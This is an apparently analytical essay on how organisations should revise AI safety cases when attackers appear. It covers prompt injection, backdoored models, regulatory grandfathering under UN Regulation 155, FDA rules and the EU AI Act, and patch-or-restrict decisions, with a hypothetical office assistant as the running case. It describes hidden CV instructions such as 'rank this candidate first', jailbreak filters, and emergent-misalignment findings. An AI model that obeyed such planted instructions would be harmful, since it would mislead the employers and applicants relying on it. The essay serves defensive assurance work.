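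Doubts about the test results are easier to settle. The company can ask an independent laboratory to rerun the 10,000 documents on its own computers. If the results match, it no longer matters who could have edited the originals. This restores the evidence about ordinary use, but a backdoored model would pass the tests the second time as easily as the first.

Restricting what the assistant can do limits the harm from a backdoor as well as from a prompt injection. Without a record, nobody can estimate how likely the model is to have a backdoor. But if the company restricts the assistant until the worst possible harm is acceptable, the safety case holds even if the model does have one. For example, a list of approved addresses prevents the assistant from sending contracts to strangers, whether the instruction comes from an e-mail or a backdoor. Software from a source the company trusts must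 enforce the list, because whoever tampered with the model may also have tampered with the supplier's filters.

The company may also decide to accept the remaining risk. It should then state in the safety case which period has no record, who could have altered the model during that time, and what the worst plausible result would be. These details give managers more to assess than a general statement that the supplier is reputable.

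### Products older than the rules

Makers of industrial equipment have faced a similar gap in their records. IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2018), known as IEC 62443-4-1, sets out how to develop products securely. Makers of older products cannot show that they followed a process that did not exist at the time. exida, a company that certifies such products, recommends asking four questions about each requirement:

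- Did the developers follow this process originally?
- Can they apply it effectively to the product as it is now?
- Can they apply it to future versions?
- If it reveals security problems, which of them must they fix?

Of the standard's 47 requirements, exida suggests applying 19 to the existing product, including writing a threat model and attacking the product to find weaknesses. It suggests applying the other 28 only to future work. These include securing the computers used for development and protecting the keys used to sign software. They would have kept an intruder out of the original code, but the maker can't meet them retroactively.

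Reviewing all the old code is usually impractical. exida says an automatic checker may produce tens of thousands of warnings the first time developers run it on a large product. The company advises them to start with the parts that matter most for security and work through the rest in later releases.

Medical device makers have a formal category for this situation, called "legacy software". IEC's *Medical device software* (2015) defines it as software that is legally on the market but lacks sufficient objective evidence that its developers followed the current standard. The definition does not imply that they worked badly. iTeh's *Medical device software*, a standards seller's summary, says that makers have to compare their records with current requirements, manage the risks and document the software's continued use. Rules for cars also allow for older designs.

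This approach is reasonable for accidental faults, because years of use tend to reveal them. A pump that has given correct doses for ten years probably has few serious errors in the functions that nurses use every day. But those ten years are little evidence against a backdoor that its owner has not used yet. Certifiers can therefore accept an old product with an incomplete history more safely when few people had a motive to tamper with it, or when other equipment limits the damage it could do.

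## When a new threat requires a new approval

Grandfathering lets an approved product stay under the old rules after the rules change. It usually ends when the maker changes the product enough to need a new approval. EU product law calls such a change a substantial modification, and the changed-product rule for aircraft, 14 CFR 21.101, works similarly.

Grandfathering spares makers from redesigning everything they sell each time a rule changes, but it works poorly against attackers. Under most approval rules, including those for aircraft, a product needs a new assessment only when it changes, so an old approval stays valid while attacks improve.

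### Cars designed before the security rules

The rules for cars are a partial exception. The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires a manufacturer to hold a certificate for its "cyber security management system", the processes it uses to find and reduce the risk of attack. The manufacturer must also assess the risks to each type of vehicle, protect against them and test the protection. The threats it must consider include false satellite-navigation messages, infected USB sticks and dishonest staff with access to its servers.

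These duties continue after approval. The manufacturer has to watch for attacks, including on cars it has already sold, and check whether its protections still work against new threats. At least once a year it must report the results to the approval authority and confirm that the protections remain effective. If they don't, the authority can demand a remedy, and it can withdraw the certificate if the response is inadequate. The certificate also expires after three years at most. If the manufacturer loses the certificate, it can also lose the approval of every vehicle type that relied on it. A manufacturer can therefore lose an approval because attacks have improved, even if the car hasn't changed.

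The regulation dates from 2021, so a manufacturer could not have followed its process for a car designed ten years earlier. It therefore has a fallback for cars, goods vehicles and trailers first approved before 1 July 2024. If a manufacturer can show that the design could not have followed the process, it may instead show that "cyber security was adequately considered" during development. If one of the listed protections is technically infeasible, the manufacturer may use a suitable alternative. According to the amendment history kept by GlobalAutoRegs, a 2022 supplement clarified how the fallback applies when a manufacturer seeks to extend an old approval after the July 2024 date.

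The fallback exempts only the car's development process, so the finished car still needs working protection and some means of detecting attacks. It also refers only to technical feasibility, not cost, which was Porsche's problem. Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan and the 718 Boxster and Cayman in the EU because it considered redeveloping their electrical architecture to comply too expensive and slow (BusinessLIVE, 2024). In Carsifu's *Porsche to stop sales of Macan in EU due to cybersecurity rules* (2023), a Porsche spokesman gave cost as the reason for the Macan's withdrawal.

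Press reports listed nine models as withdrawn because of the regulation. S&P Global Mobility, a market research firm, checked with its production forecasters and confirmed five: the three Porsches and Audi's R8 and TT. It estimates that adapting an existing model costs over $1 million, even for a small car with few features, and considers withdrawal sensible for cars that sell slowly or are near the end of production.

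The number of cars still to be sold matters because the cost of re-engineering is mostly fixed. If a new electrical architecture costs €60 million, it adds €300 per car over 200,000 more cars, but €6,000 per car over 10,000. The Macan had been on sale since 2014 and the 718 since 2016, and Porsche already planned electric successors. Hogg (2024) suggests in Fortune that Chinese carmakers could benefit from the gap.

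Withdrawing a model limits how many cars have the old design, but doesn't protect those already on the road. The EU deadline applied to new registrations, so owners could keep driving their Macans. Autocar's *Porsche Macan to stay in UK as EU sales end* reports that Porsche kept selling the same car in Britain. These reports show what compliance would have cost, but none describes an attack on the withdrawn models, so they don't show how dangerous the cars were.

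### Medical devices cleared before 2023

Since 29 March 2023, section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required security evidence for new medical devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The applicant must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale, maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and list the software components. The applicant must also provide patches, and must do so as soon as possible for the most serious vulnerabilities.

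Section 524B does not apply to applications made before it took effect. A device cleared earlier can stay in use, and its maker can keep producing it. The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had 521 entries in October 2022. Some of the devices' makers had considered attacks, because the FDA had published advice on security since 2014, but none of the devices had to meet section 524B to reach the market.

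A maker needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or for a major change to its intended use. The new application then has to meet section 524B, even if the original device did not. FDA guidance from 2017 makes an exception for a change that strengthens security and has no other effect on the device. The maker of an infusion pump could therefore close an unused network port without asking for a new clearance.

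Retraining an AI model would seldom qualify for that exception, because training an X-ray model to resist altered images, for example, may also change how it reads some ordinary X-rays. But US law lets the FDA authorise a "predetermined change control plan", which describes future changes and how the maker will test them. Changes that follow the plan need no further application.

The FDA has also started to ask about attacks on the models themselves. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices gives data poisoning, model evasion and model theft as examples of threats that makers should address when they apply, so a maker that never applies again will not have to address them.

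### The EU AI Act and systems already on sale

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or as safety components of medical devices. The company's office assistant would probably not be high-risk while it summarises and files documents. If its supplier sold another version to rank job applications, that version would be on the high-risk list. It would also read CVs from strangers, who each have a reason to hide an instruction such as "rank this candidate first" in white text.

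The European Commission's text of *Article 15* treats accidents and attacks separately. Paragraph 4 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Paragraph 5 requires them to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance, and names data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, and adversarial examples. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) draws the same distinction. A supplier could use 10,000 clean runs as evidence for paragraph 4, but would need attack tests for paragraph 5.

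Paragraph 5 requires protection appropriate to the circumstances and risks, but sets no maximum attack success rate. It is also unclear whether an authorised user who jailbreaks a system counts as an unauthorised third party. An applicant who hides instructions in a CV fits that description better.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Under Article 111, which the regulation also rewrote, a high-risk system already on the market on the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and users must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes.

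The Omnibus applies this exemption to a whole type and model. If the supplier lawfully sells one copy of its CV-ranking system on 1 December 2027, it may sell identical copies in 2035 without meeting Article 15. The rules for cars are stricter. Porsche could not keep selling new Macans in the EU just because it had already sold others.

| | Cars in the EU | Medical devices in the US | High-risk AI in the EU |
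|---|---|---|---|
| Older units already in use | May stay | May stay | May stay, but public-authority systems must comply by August 2030 |
| New copies of an old design | Need security approval | Allowed under the old clearance | Allowed while the design is unchanged |
| What can lead to a new assessment | A change that affects security, or expiry of the maker's certificate | A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | A substantial modification |
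| Duty under the new rules when attacks improve | Monitor, respond and report yearly | Monitor and provide patches | Keep security at an appropriate level |

For systems the Act does cover, Article 15 requires appropriate security "throughout their lifecycle", so a supplier could break the law by doing nothing while attacks improve. But under the European Commission's text of *Article 43*, a system that has passed its conformity assessment (the check that it meets the Act's requirements) must be reassessed only after a substantial modification. Between assessments, it is largely up to the supplier to notice that its protection has become too weak.

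Some suppliers may not need a separate assessment for Article 15's security requirements. The Omnibus treats a system as meeting them if it fulfils the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products. This avoids duplicated work, but a supplier that tested only its login system and network connections would not have learned how its system responds to hidden instructions in CVs.

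An approved system can also become less safe when another system changes. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's surgical risk and another uses that estimate to set its alarm thresholds. A routine update to the first may make the second less accurate, even though nobody has changed the second and neither has undergone a substantial modification.

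### Does adversarial fine-tuning create a new system?

Suppose that in 2029 applicants discover a new way to hide instructions from the CV-ranking system, and the supplier wants to retrain the model to resist it. In the European Commission's text of the Act, *Recital 128* explains that a changed system counts as new if its intended purpose changes or if the change "may affect the compliance" of the system with the Act. For systems already on the market when the rules start, *Recital 177* gives the term "significant change" the same meaning in substance.

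The system would still rank applicants, so its purpose would stay the same and the answer depends on whether retraining affects compliance. Recital 128 does not distinguish changes for the better from changes for the worse, and Angioni and colleagues found that retraining can introduce new failures. Both points weaken a supplier's argument that retraining only improves compliance by making the model more resistant to attack. If the retrained model wrongly rejected more applicants with unusual careers, its declared accuracy might no longer be correct. A cautious lawyer would probably advise the supplier to treat the retraining as a substantial modification unless its tests ruled out such effects.

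CERRE regards even routine retraining on fresh data of the same kind as a grey area, and the same goes for an upgrade that replaces the underlying general-purpose model. In June 2026 the Commission was still writing guidelines on the question. (CERRE's series received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would all benefit from clear rules and few repeat assessments.)

The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, has studied the more empirical approach of measuring how much a general-purpose model's behaviour changes after modification. Such a measure could also help with fine-tuning, provided it covers adversarial inputs as well as ordinary ones.

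Planning the change in advance might avoid the problem. Article 43 exempts changes that the provider determined and documented at the initial assessment, but only for systems that "continue to learn" after release. Recital 128 describes such learning as automatic adaptation, which does not obviously include a supplier's decision to retrain a model after an attack. CERRE takes a broader view and considers the hospital's routine update unlikely to be a substantial modification, because a change plan declared in advance covers it.

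If that view prevails, the supplier could plan for adversarial fine-tuning from the start. The plan could name the kinds of attack to train on, require adaptive tests after each update, and limit the loss of ordinary accuracy. Let $A(\theta_0)$ be the accuracy of the assessed model in per cent and $A(\theta_k)$ its accuracy after update $k$. The plan might require

$$A(\theta_k) \ge A(\theta_0) - 1.$$

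The plan has to compare each update with the assessed model. If it compared each update only with the previous one, twelve monthly updates that each lost 0.9 points of accuracy would all pass, even though accuracy would have fallen by 10.8 points in total.

A grandfathered system can't easily use the exemption for planned changes, because it never had an initial assessment under the Act in which to declare a plan. CERRE notes that general-purpose AI systems lack a baseline for the same reason. The exemption is therefore least available to the older systems that are most likely to need security work.

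### The incentive to leave a weakness alone

For a grandfathered system, a substantial modification brings in all of the Act's high-risk requirements, including those on data, documentation and human oversight. A supplier that wants to fix one weakness may have to pay for all of that as well. Let $b$ be what the supplier expects to gain from the fix, $f$ the cost of the fix itself, $K$ the cost of full compliance, and $s$ the chance that the authorities treat the fix as a substantial modification. The fix pays for itself only if

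$$b > f + sK.$$

If $b$ is €200,000, $f$ is €50,000 and $K$ is €1 million, the supplier will go ahead only if it thinks $s$ is below 15%. The harm to honest applicants who lose jobs to cheats enters this calculation only if it costs the supplier something, for example through lawsuits or lost customers.

Putting a filter in front of the model would not clearly avoid the cost, because Recital 128 lists a change of software architecture among those that may affect compliance. A customer who fixes the system takes a different risk because, according to CERRE, anyone whose changes make a system high-risk may become its provider and take on all of a provider's duties. The Omnibus requires the original supplier to help the new provider with documents and technical access, unless the supplier had clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one.

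There is no direct evidence yet of suppliers withholding fixes for this reason, because the requirements have not started to apply. The effect will probably be small for language models that suppliers replace every few months, since ordinary upgrades will soon end their exemption. It could be much larger for AI built into hospital equipment that stays in use for 15 years, where leaving the design alone is already normal.

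Regulators could reduce the incentive without exempting every security fix from review. The FDA's exception works for changes with no side effects, such as a list of approved e-mail addresses that a program enforces outside the model. UN Regulation 155 is a better precedent for retraining. A manufacturer must notify the approval authority of any change that affects a car's security, and the authority can accept the change under the existing approval or ask for further assessment and tests. Under a similar rule, the supplier of the CV-ranking system could submit its attack tests and a comparison of the old and new rankings, and the authority could review them without reopening the rest of the approval.

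## Patch, rebuild or restrict

A regulator that reviews only a repair assumes that the rest of the approval is still sound. The owner has to decide whether it is, even where no law requires a new approval. The arguments for rebuilding the safety case, patching it, or restricting the system all depend on premises that are true of some systems and false of others.

### Starting again

The argument for rebuilding runs as follows:

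1. A safety case supports its claim only where its assumptions hold.
2. Nearly every branch of the case uses the benign-input assumption.
3. Once attackers appear, nearly every branch therefore loses its support.
4. The owner therefore has to argue for the claim afresh.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) comes close to this view. Classical assurance relies on a system behaving as specified and on engineers having analysed all its hazards, so the safety argument stays largely fixed until the design changes. But an AI model's behaviour can change with how people prompt it, and its supplier may make updates that the owner doesn't control. The paper concludes that owners have to keep regenerating claims and evidence as the system changes.

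*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) records "defeaters", which are reasons an argument might fail, and treats the argument as incomplete until they are answered. The possibility that an attacker is choosing the inputs is a defeater for any claim that rests on ordinary tests.

An incomplete argument can still be worth something. Nigam, Pretschner and Ruess (2018), in *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering*, describe confidence in a safety argument with three numbers that add up to 1: belief $B$, disbelief $D$ and uncertainty $U$. If nobody has assessed the system's security, they reduce the first two by a weight $w$, which expresses how much security matters to safety:

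$$B' = \frac{B}{1+w}, \qquad D' = \frac{D}{1+w}, \qquad U' = 1 - B' - D'.$$

In their example, belief starts at 0.70, disbelief at 0.20 and uncertainty at 0.10, and the weight is 2. Without a security assessment, belief falls to 0.23 and uncertainty rises to 0.70. Disbelief also falls, to 0.07, because a missing assessment does not show that the system is unsafe. If an assessment had found the security risk acceptable, belief would have risen to 0.90. The weight is a matter of judgement, so these numbers only illustrate the reasoning.

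Whether nearly every branch uses the benign-input assumption depends on the system. Only two of the seven parts of the office assistant's case failed the tracing test. The share is higher for a product that consists of little more than a language model, because almost every claim about it concerns how it responds to inputs.

A branch's conclusion can also fail while much of its content, such as the list of hazards and the results on ordinary traffic, remains usable. An owner who discards this material has to produce it again. Bloomfield and colleagues designed their method to add to existing cases, not to replace them.

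The owner doesn't have to rebuild the whole case if they can make the assumption true again, for example by accepting only signed mail from colleagues. They then need a new argument about signatures and can keep the old one for the rest. If they do rebuild, and the same people write the new case, those people may repeat the unstated assumption that undermined the old one.

### Repairing what broke

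Patching makes sense if the owner can trace the effects of a fix, notice new attacks in time, and repair the system before serious harm occurs. Clymer and colleagues' example relies on continuous testing and repair. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) try to block whole classes of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Like Clymer and colleagues, they do not aim for a defence that resists every attack.

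*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) offers a way to trace the effects of a failed assumption. STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, is a method for finding hazards in the way the parts of a system control one another. If each claim in a safety case links to an item in that analysis, an owner who learns that an assumption has failed can find the claims to revise.

However, those links connect documents, so an owner can use them to find every claim that mentions the mail filter, but not which of a model's behaviours changed when the supplier retrained it.

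Changes to a neural network can have effects far from their target. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a model to write insecure code made it misbehave on questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a 27.7% rate of such misbehaviour in one experiment. The rate fell to zero when the researchers suppressed a small part of the model's internal activity throughout the training, but editing the weights afterwards did not remove the tendency. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) reports that earlier training can link two behaviours, so that later fine-tuning on one brings out the other. So a company could test a model thoroughly, find nothing wrong, and see a problem appear only when the supplier patches it.

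These experiments show that an owner cannot assume a narrow change to a model has narrow effects. They don't show that adversarial fine-tuning is dangerous, because training a model to resist attacks is very different from training it on insecure code. Even the insecure code had much less effect when the training presented it as material for a security course.

A fix that does not change the model's weights can cause similar problems. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) tested methods that make a model refuse harmful requests by altering its internal activations as it runs. For each harmful prompt that a model had answered, they generated 19 harmful variants and ten harmless prompts that shared its structure or its alarming words. The altered models could refuse many more of the harmless prompts even when their scores on a general knowledge test barely changed.

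These were small open models, so the effect may be smaller in commercial ones, but the company should still check for the same kind of damage. A patch against hidden instructions to forward contracts might also make the assistant ignore an employee who asks it to forward one.

The evidence on rapid repair is encouraging for attacks that resemble known ones. Peng and colleagues took one successful example of each of six kinds of jailbreak, had a language model write up to 1,000 imitations of each, and trained a filter on them. The filter cut the success rate more than 240-fold for attacks of the same kinds and more than 15-fold for variants it had not seen. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly.

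Suppose an attack originally worked 60% of the time. The 240-fold reduction for the original kind of attack leaves a success rate of 0.25%, and the 15-fold reduction for variants leaves 4%. If tries are independent, an attacker with 50 tries has about a 12% chance of succeeding at least once with the original kind, but an 87% chance with a variant. The filter would delay this attacker, and the company would soon need another patch.

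The experiment also assumed that somebody would detect successful jailbreaks afterwards. This assumption is reasonable when the answer itself is harmful, such as instructions for a weapon, because a reviewer can read it. It is less reasonable for the office assistant, whose summary can look normal after an attack.

Attackers may be faster than the people making repairs. Peng and colleagues mention a defence that others publicly broke within hours of its release. Clymer and colleagues allow a month for repairs, but they call that figure arbitrary and advise developers to practise their response before release. Their simulation also assumes that a new jailbreak does not change how many people try to cause harm, but a working jailbreak might well attract more. Even a repair made within an hour cannot undo some harms, such as a stranger receiving last quarter's contracts.

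### Taking away the exposure

The argument for restriction is simpler. The old safety case was sound while attackers could not reach the system, so it is sound again if the owner removes their access. Airbus made much the same point in 2007 when it objected to a draft rule. It told the FAA that the only sure way to keep an aircraft free of vulnerabilities was to have no link with the outside world, though it was not proposing to disconnect aircraft.

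Regulators sometimes accept restriction instead of a technical fix. The FAA's *Flightdeck Security on Large Cargo Airplanes* (2003) let cargo airlines choose between fitting reinforced cockpit doors and adopting approved security procedures. Cargo aircraft carry few people, so an airline can control who boards. Passenger airlines, which carry members of the public, did not get this choice.

Many AI products, like passenger airlines, have to be open to customers. A company that sells a customer service chatbot cannot keep customers away from it without in effect withdrawing the product. Partial restriction can preserve more of the value. Suppose the office assistant saves staff 1,000 hours a year on outside mail, 800 by summarising it and 200 by sending replies. If the company stops the replies, it keeps 80% of the benefit and removes the easiest way for an attacker to steal a contract.

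Restrictions also need evidence, because isolation can fail without anyone noticing. Clymer and colleagues would restrict access to their hypothetical assistant only in an extreme case. A real developer might hesitate to cut off paying customers, so a developer whose safety case relies on restricting access should specify who can order the restriction and how quickly it would take effect.

### The cockpit door

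Reinforced cockpit doors restrict who can reach the controls. They are also a patch, because airlines fitted them to aircraft whose approval otherwise stayed the same.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Congress told the FAA to have airlines strengthen their cockpit doors. The FAA's *Security Considerations in the Design of the Flightdeck on Transport Category Airplanes* (2002) required each door to withstand blows of 300 joules, 50% more than the highest level in an existing standard for secure doors. The doors also had to resist handgun bullets and grenade fragments. Airlines had until April 2003 to install them.

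The FAA considered many of the side effects of a stronger cockpit door. The door could cause dangerous pressure differences if the aircraft lost cabin pressure, trap the pilots after an accident, or keep out rescuers. It could also keep out the cabin crew if the pilots fell ill, especially since the new rule took away flight attendants' cockpit keys. The FAA therefore required another way for flight attendants to enter in an emergency.

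On the Airbus A320 that Germanwings later operated, a crew member could enter an emergency code on a keypad outside the cockpit door. A buzzer sounded in the cockpit for 15 seconds, and if nobody responded, the door unlocked for five seconds. A pilot could refuse entry by moving a switch to "lock", which disabled the keypad for five minutes. The crew could therefore reach an unconscious pilot, but a pilot who was awake could still keep out an intruder.

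The cockpit door's access system could not protect the aircraft from a conscious pilot who wanted to keep the captain out. On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings flight 9525 left the cockpit during the cruise. *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), the report by the French air accident investigation agency BEA, records that 29 seconds later the co-pilot changed the autopilot's target altitude from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. He kept the door locked while people outside used the keypad and the interphone, knocked, and then struck the door violently. About ten minutes after the descent began, the aircraft hit a mountainside, killing all 150 people on board.

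Regulators had assumed the security threat would come from outside the cockpit. The BEA found that nobody had fully considered a threat from inside when the rules were first written or later refined, and concluded that "a door cannot address a risk that could be present from both sides."

The BEA still judged hijacking to be a greater threat than a pilot's suicide, and recommended no change to the doors. It considered fingerprint readers, a key for the departing pilot to carry, and moving the door so that the toilet was inside the protected area, but found that these ideas would weaken security or add cost with little or no security benefit.

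Three days after the crash, EASA recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times, or take equivalent measures. The FAA had suggested in 2002 that a flight attendant could stay in the cockpit whenever one pilot left, in case of sudden illness. The BEA thought the practice could help because the second person could open the door, but it also gives another person access to the controls. The practice also cannot stop every determined pilot. In 1982, a Japan Airlines captain forced an airliner into the sea while the co-pilot tried to raise its nose.

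The FAA's patch was reasonable, but it gave more power to whoever was alone in the cockpit. An owner assessing a safeguard should therefore ask who could misuse it, as well as what it might break. In the office assistant's case, anyone who can edit the list of approved addresses could misuse it.

The FAA also treated old and new aircraft differently. Its *Security Considerations on the Flightdeck of Transport Category Airplanes* (2005) rejected double doors for existing aircraft because fitting them would be complicated and slow, but said they might be more feasible in new designs. HSToday, a security news site, reports that the FAA later required a secondary barrier on new commercial aircraft but not on existing ones. An AI company could similarly patch the model it uses now and build a new safety case for its successor.

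### One model in two places

Suppose a company runs two copies of the same model. One is in a sealed room, where three trusted engineers type every input. The other answers anyone on the internet. A safety case based on ordinary tests may be adequate for the copy in the room but badly inadequate for the copy online, even though their weights and test results are identical.

This supports the view that a safety case covers a model only in particular surroundings. It also supports restriction, because moving the online copy into the room would make the old safety case apply again, as long as nobody had altered its weights.

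Putting one copy online can still expose the sealed copy to attack. Attackers can practise on the online copy until they find a text that misleads it. If an engineer then types a web page passage containing that text into the sealed copy, the attack may well work on that copy too. The company should therefore reassess the sealed copy when it puts the other online, even though nothing in the room has changed.

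### A published attack that nobody has used

Suppose a researcher publishes an attack on the office assistant that anyone can copy in five minutes, and a year later nobody appears to have used it. Whether the safety case has failed depends on what the company claimed.

If the original assurance case claimed that a successful attack takes several hours of skilled work, that claim became false the day an easier attack was published. If it claimed that attacks cause less than €10,000 of harm a year, that may have been true so far. But a year with little harm is weak evidence about the next one, because someone may find a reason to attack at any time. For example, the format of civil GPS signals was public long before spoofing became a regular problem for airlines.

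The company may also be wrong to think that nobody has used the attack. If its logs would not reveal a misleading summary, a lack of reports is weak evidence that no attacks have occurred. It should therefore review the case when it learns of the publication, without waiting for the first loss. The review may be short. If the attack requires the model's weights and only the supplier has them, the company may only need to check and record that fact.

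### A fix that stops every known attack

Suppose the company has a list of 5,000 prompt injections that make the assistant send a contract to a stranger. Three suppliers offer fixes:

- A filter blocks every e-mail that matches an entry on the list.
- A stricter filter blocks every e-mail that contains an instruction of any kind.
- A mail program sends the assistant's messages only to approved addresses.

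Each fix stops all 5,000 attacks, so the company cannot use that result to choose between them. An attacker can get past the matching filter by rewording a message. The stricter filter will stop more new attacks, but it will also block a customer's request to send an invoice to a new office. The address list also stops attacks nobody has invented yet, but it does not prevent misleading summaries.

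The company needs a reason to expect a fix to work on attacks that are not on the list. An enforced limit provides one. For a filter, the best available substitute is to have capable people who know how the filter works try to beat it.

### The fortieth patch

Now suppose a company has patched its safety case 40 times in two years. Each patch was small, and a reviewer approved each one. If every patch had a 2% chance of undermining some other claim without anyone noticing, and these chances were independent, the probability that at least one did so is

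$$1 - 0.98^{40} \approx 55\%.$$

Repair delays also add up. If attackers could exploit each weakness for three days before the company repaired it, and these periods never overlapped, the system was open to attack on 120 of 730 days, or about 16% of the time.

Whether forty patches are a bad sign depends on when they came and what they repaired. If 35 came in the first six months and only one in the last six, attackers may be running out of easy weaknesses. If patches keep coming at a steady rate and most repair the same filter, the claim that the filter stops attacks has repeatedly failed, and the company should rebuild that part of the argument.

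A series of patches can also entrench an assumption that nobody has re-examined. By 2005, the FAA had published six amendments on reinforcing cockpit doors, but the threat from inside the cockpit had still not received full attention. Somebody who did not work on the earlier patches should periodically reread the whole safety case.

### When a patch is credible

These examples suggest that a patch is credible if it meets five conditions:

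1. The owner has identified the assumption that failed and checked every part of the case that used it.
2. There is a reason to expect the fix to work against untried attacks, such as an enforced limit or a test by capable people who know the design.
3. The owner has tested harmless inputs that resemble the attacks, and has considered who could misuse the new safeguard.
4. The owner would notice a successful attack in time to prevent serious harm, or a limit outside the model makes that harm impossible.
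5. The owner has decided in advance what will reopen the case, such as a published attack, a new model, or repeated repairs to the same safeguard.

The right alternative depends on which condition fails. If the owner cannot tell which parts of the case used the failed assumption, for example because provenance is missing, patching would leave unknown gaps, so the owner should rebuild the case. If the owner cannot repair the system quickly enough, restricting it will help more than rebuilding the case, because a better case does not slow an attacker down.

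None of the conditions has a numerical threshold, so two careful reviewers could disagree about, for example, whether the testers were capable enough. The owner should record these judgements so that others can challenge them later.

### Decisions for the office assistant

The company can make a separate decision for each thing the assistant does:

| Task | Main concern | Decision |
|---|---|---|
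| Summarise and file signed mail from colleagues | Forwarded text from outside | Restrict: remove outside text and attachments |
| Summarise mail from strangers | Misleading summaries | Rebuild the argument, then patch the filter when necessary |
| Change delivery dates at a customer's request | False requests | Patch: send a confirmation to the address on file |
| Send documents outside the company | Nobody can recall a stolen contract | Restrict: send only to approved addresses |

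For signed mail from colleagues, the company can keep the old argument and add evidence that signature checking and the removal of outside text both work. For mail from strangers, it needs to restate the claim to include hostile senders, whom the old case never covered. Evidence for that claim would come from new tests on harmless outside mail and from attack tests of the filter.

The company also needs a way to notice misleading summaries. Suppose staff compare a random 5% of summaries with the original e-mails, and can recognise an attack when they see one. If an attacker misleads the assistant with 20 e-mails, the chance that staff check at least one of them is

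$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

A single targeted e-mail would escape the random check 95% of the time. Random checks are therefore useful against a campaign but weak against a single attack, so staff should read the original e-mail before acting on anything important.

A changed delivery date is easier to handle if the company can reverse it until the goods leave the warehouse. A confirmation sent to the address already on file gives the real customer a chance to object. If the goods are valuable or due to leave that day, the company could delay the change until the customer replies.

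The company could agree to reopen the argument about strangers' mail if the supplier changes the model, if somebody publishes an attack that works on the assistant, or if the filter needs a third repair within three months. The assistant would then handle only signed internal mail until the company had reviewed the case.
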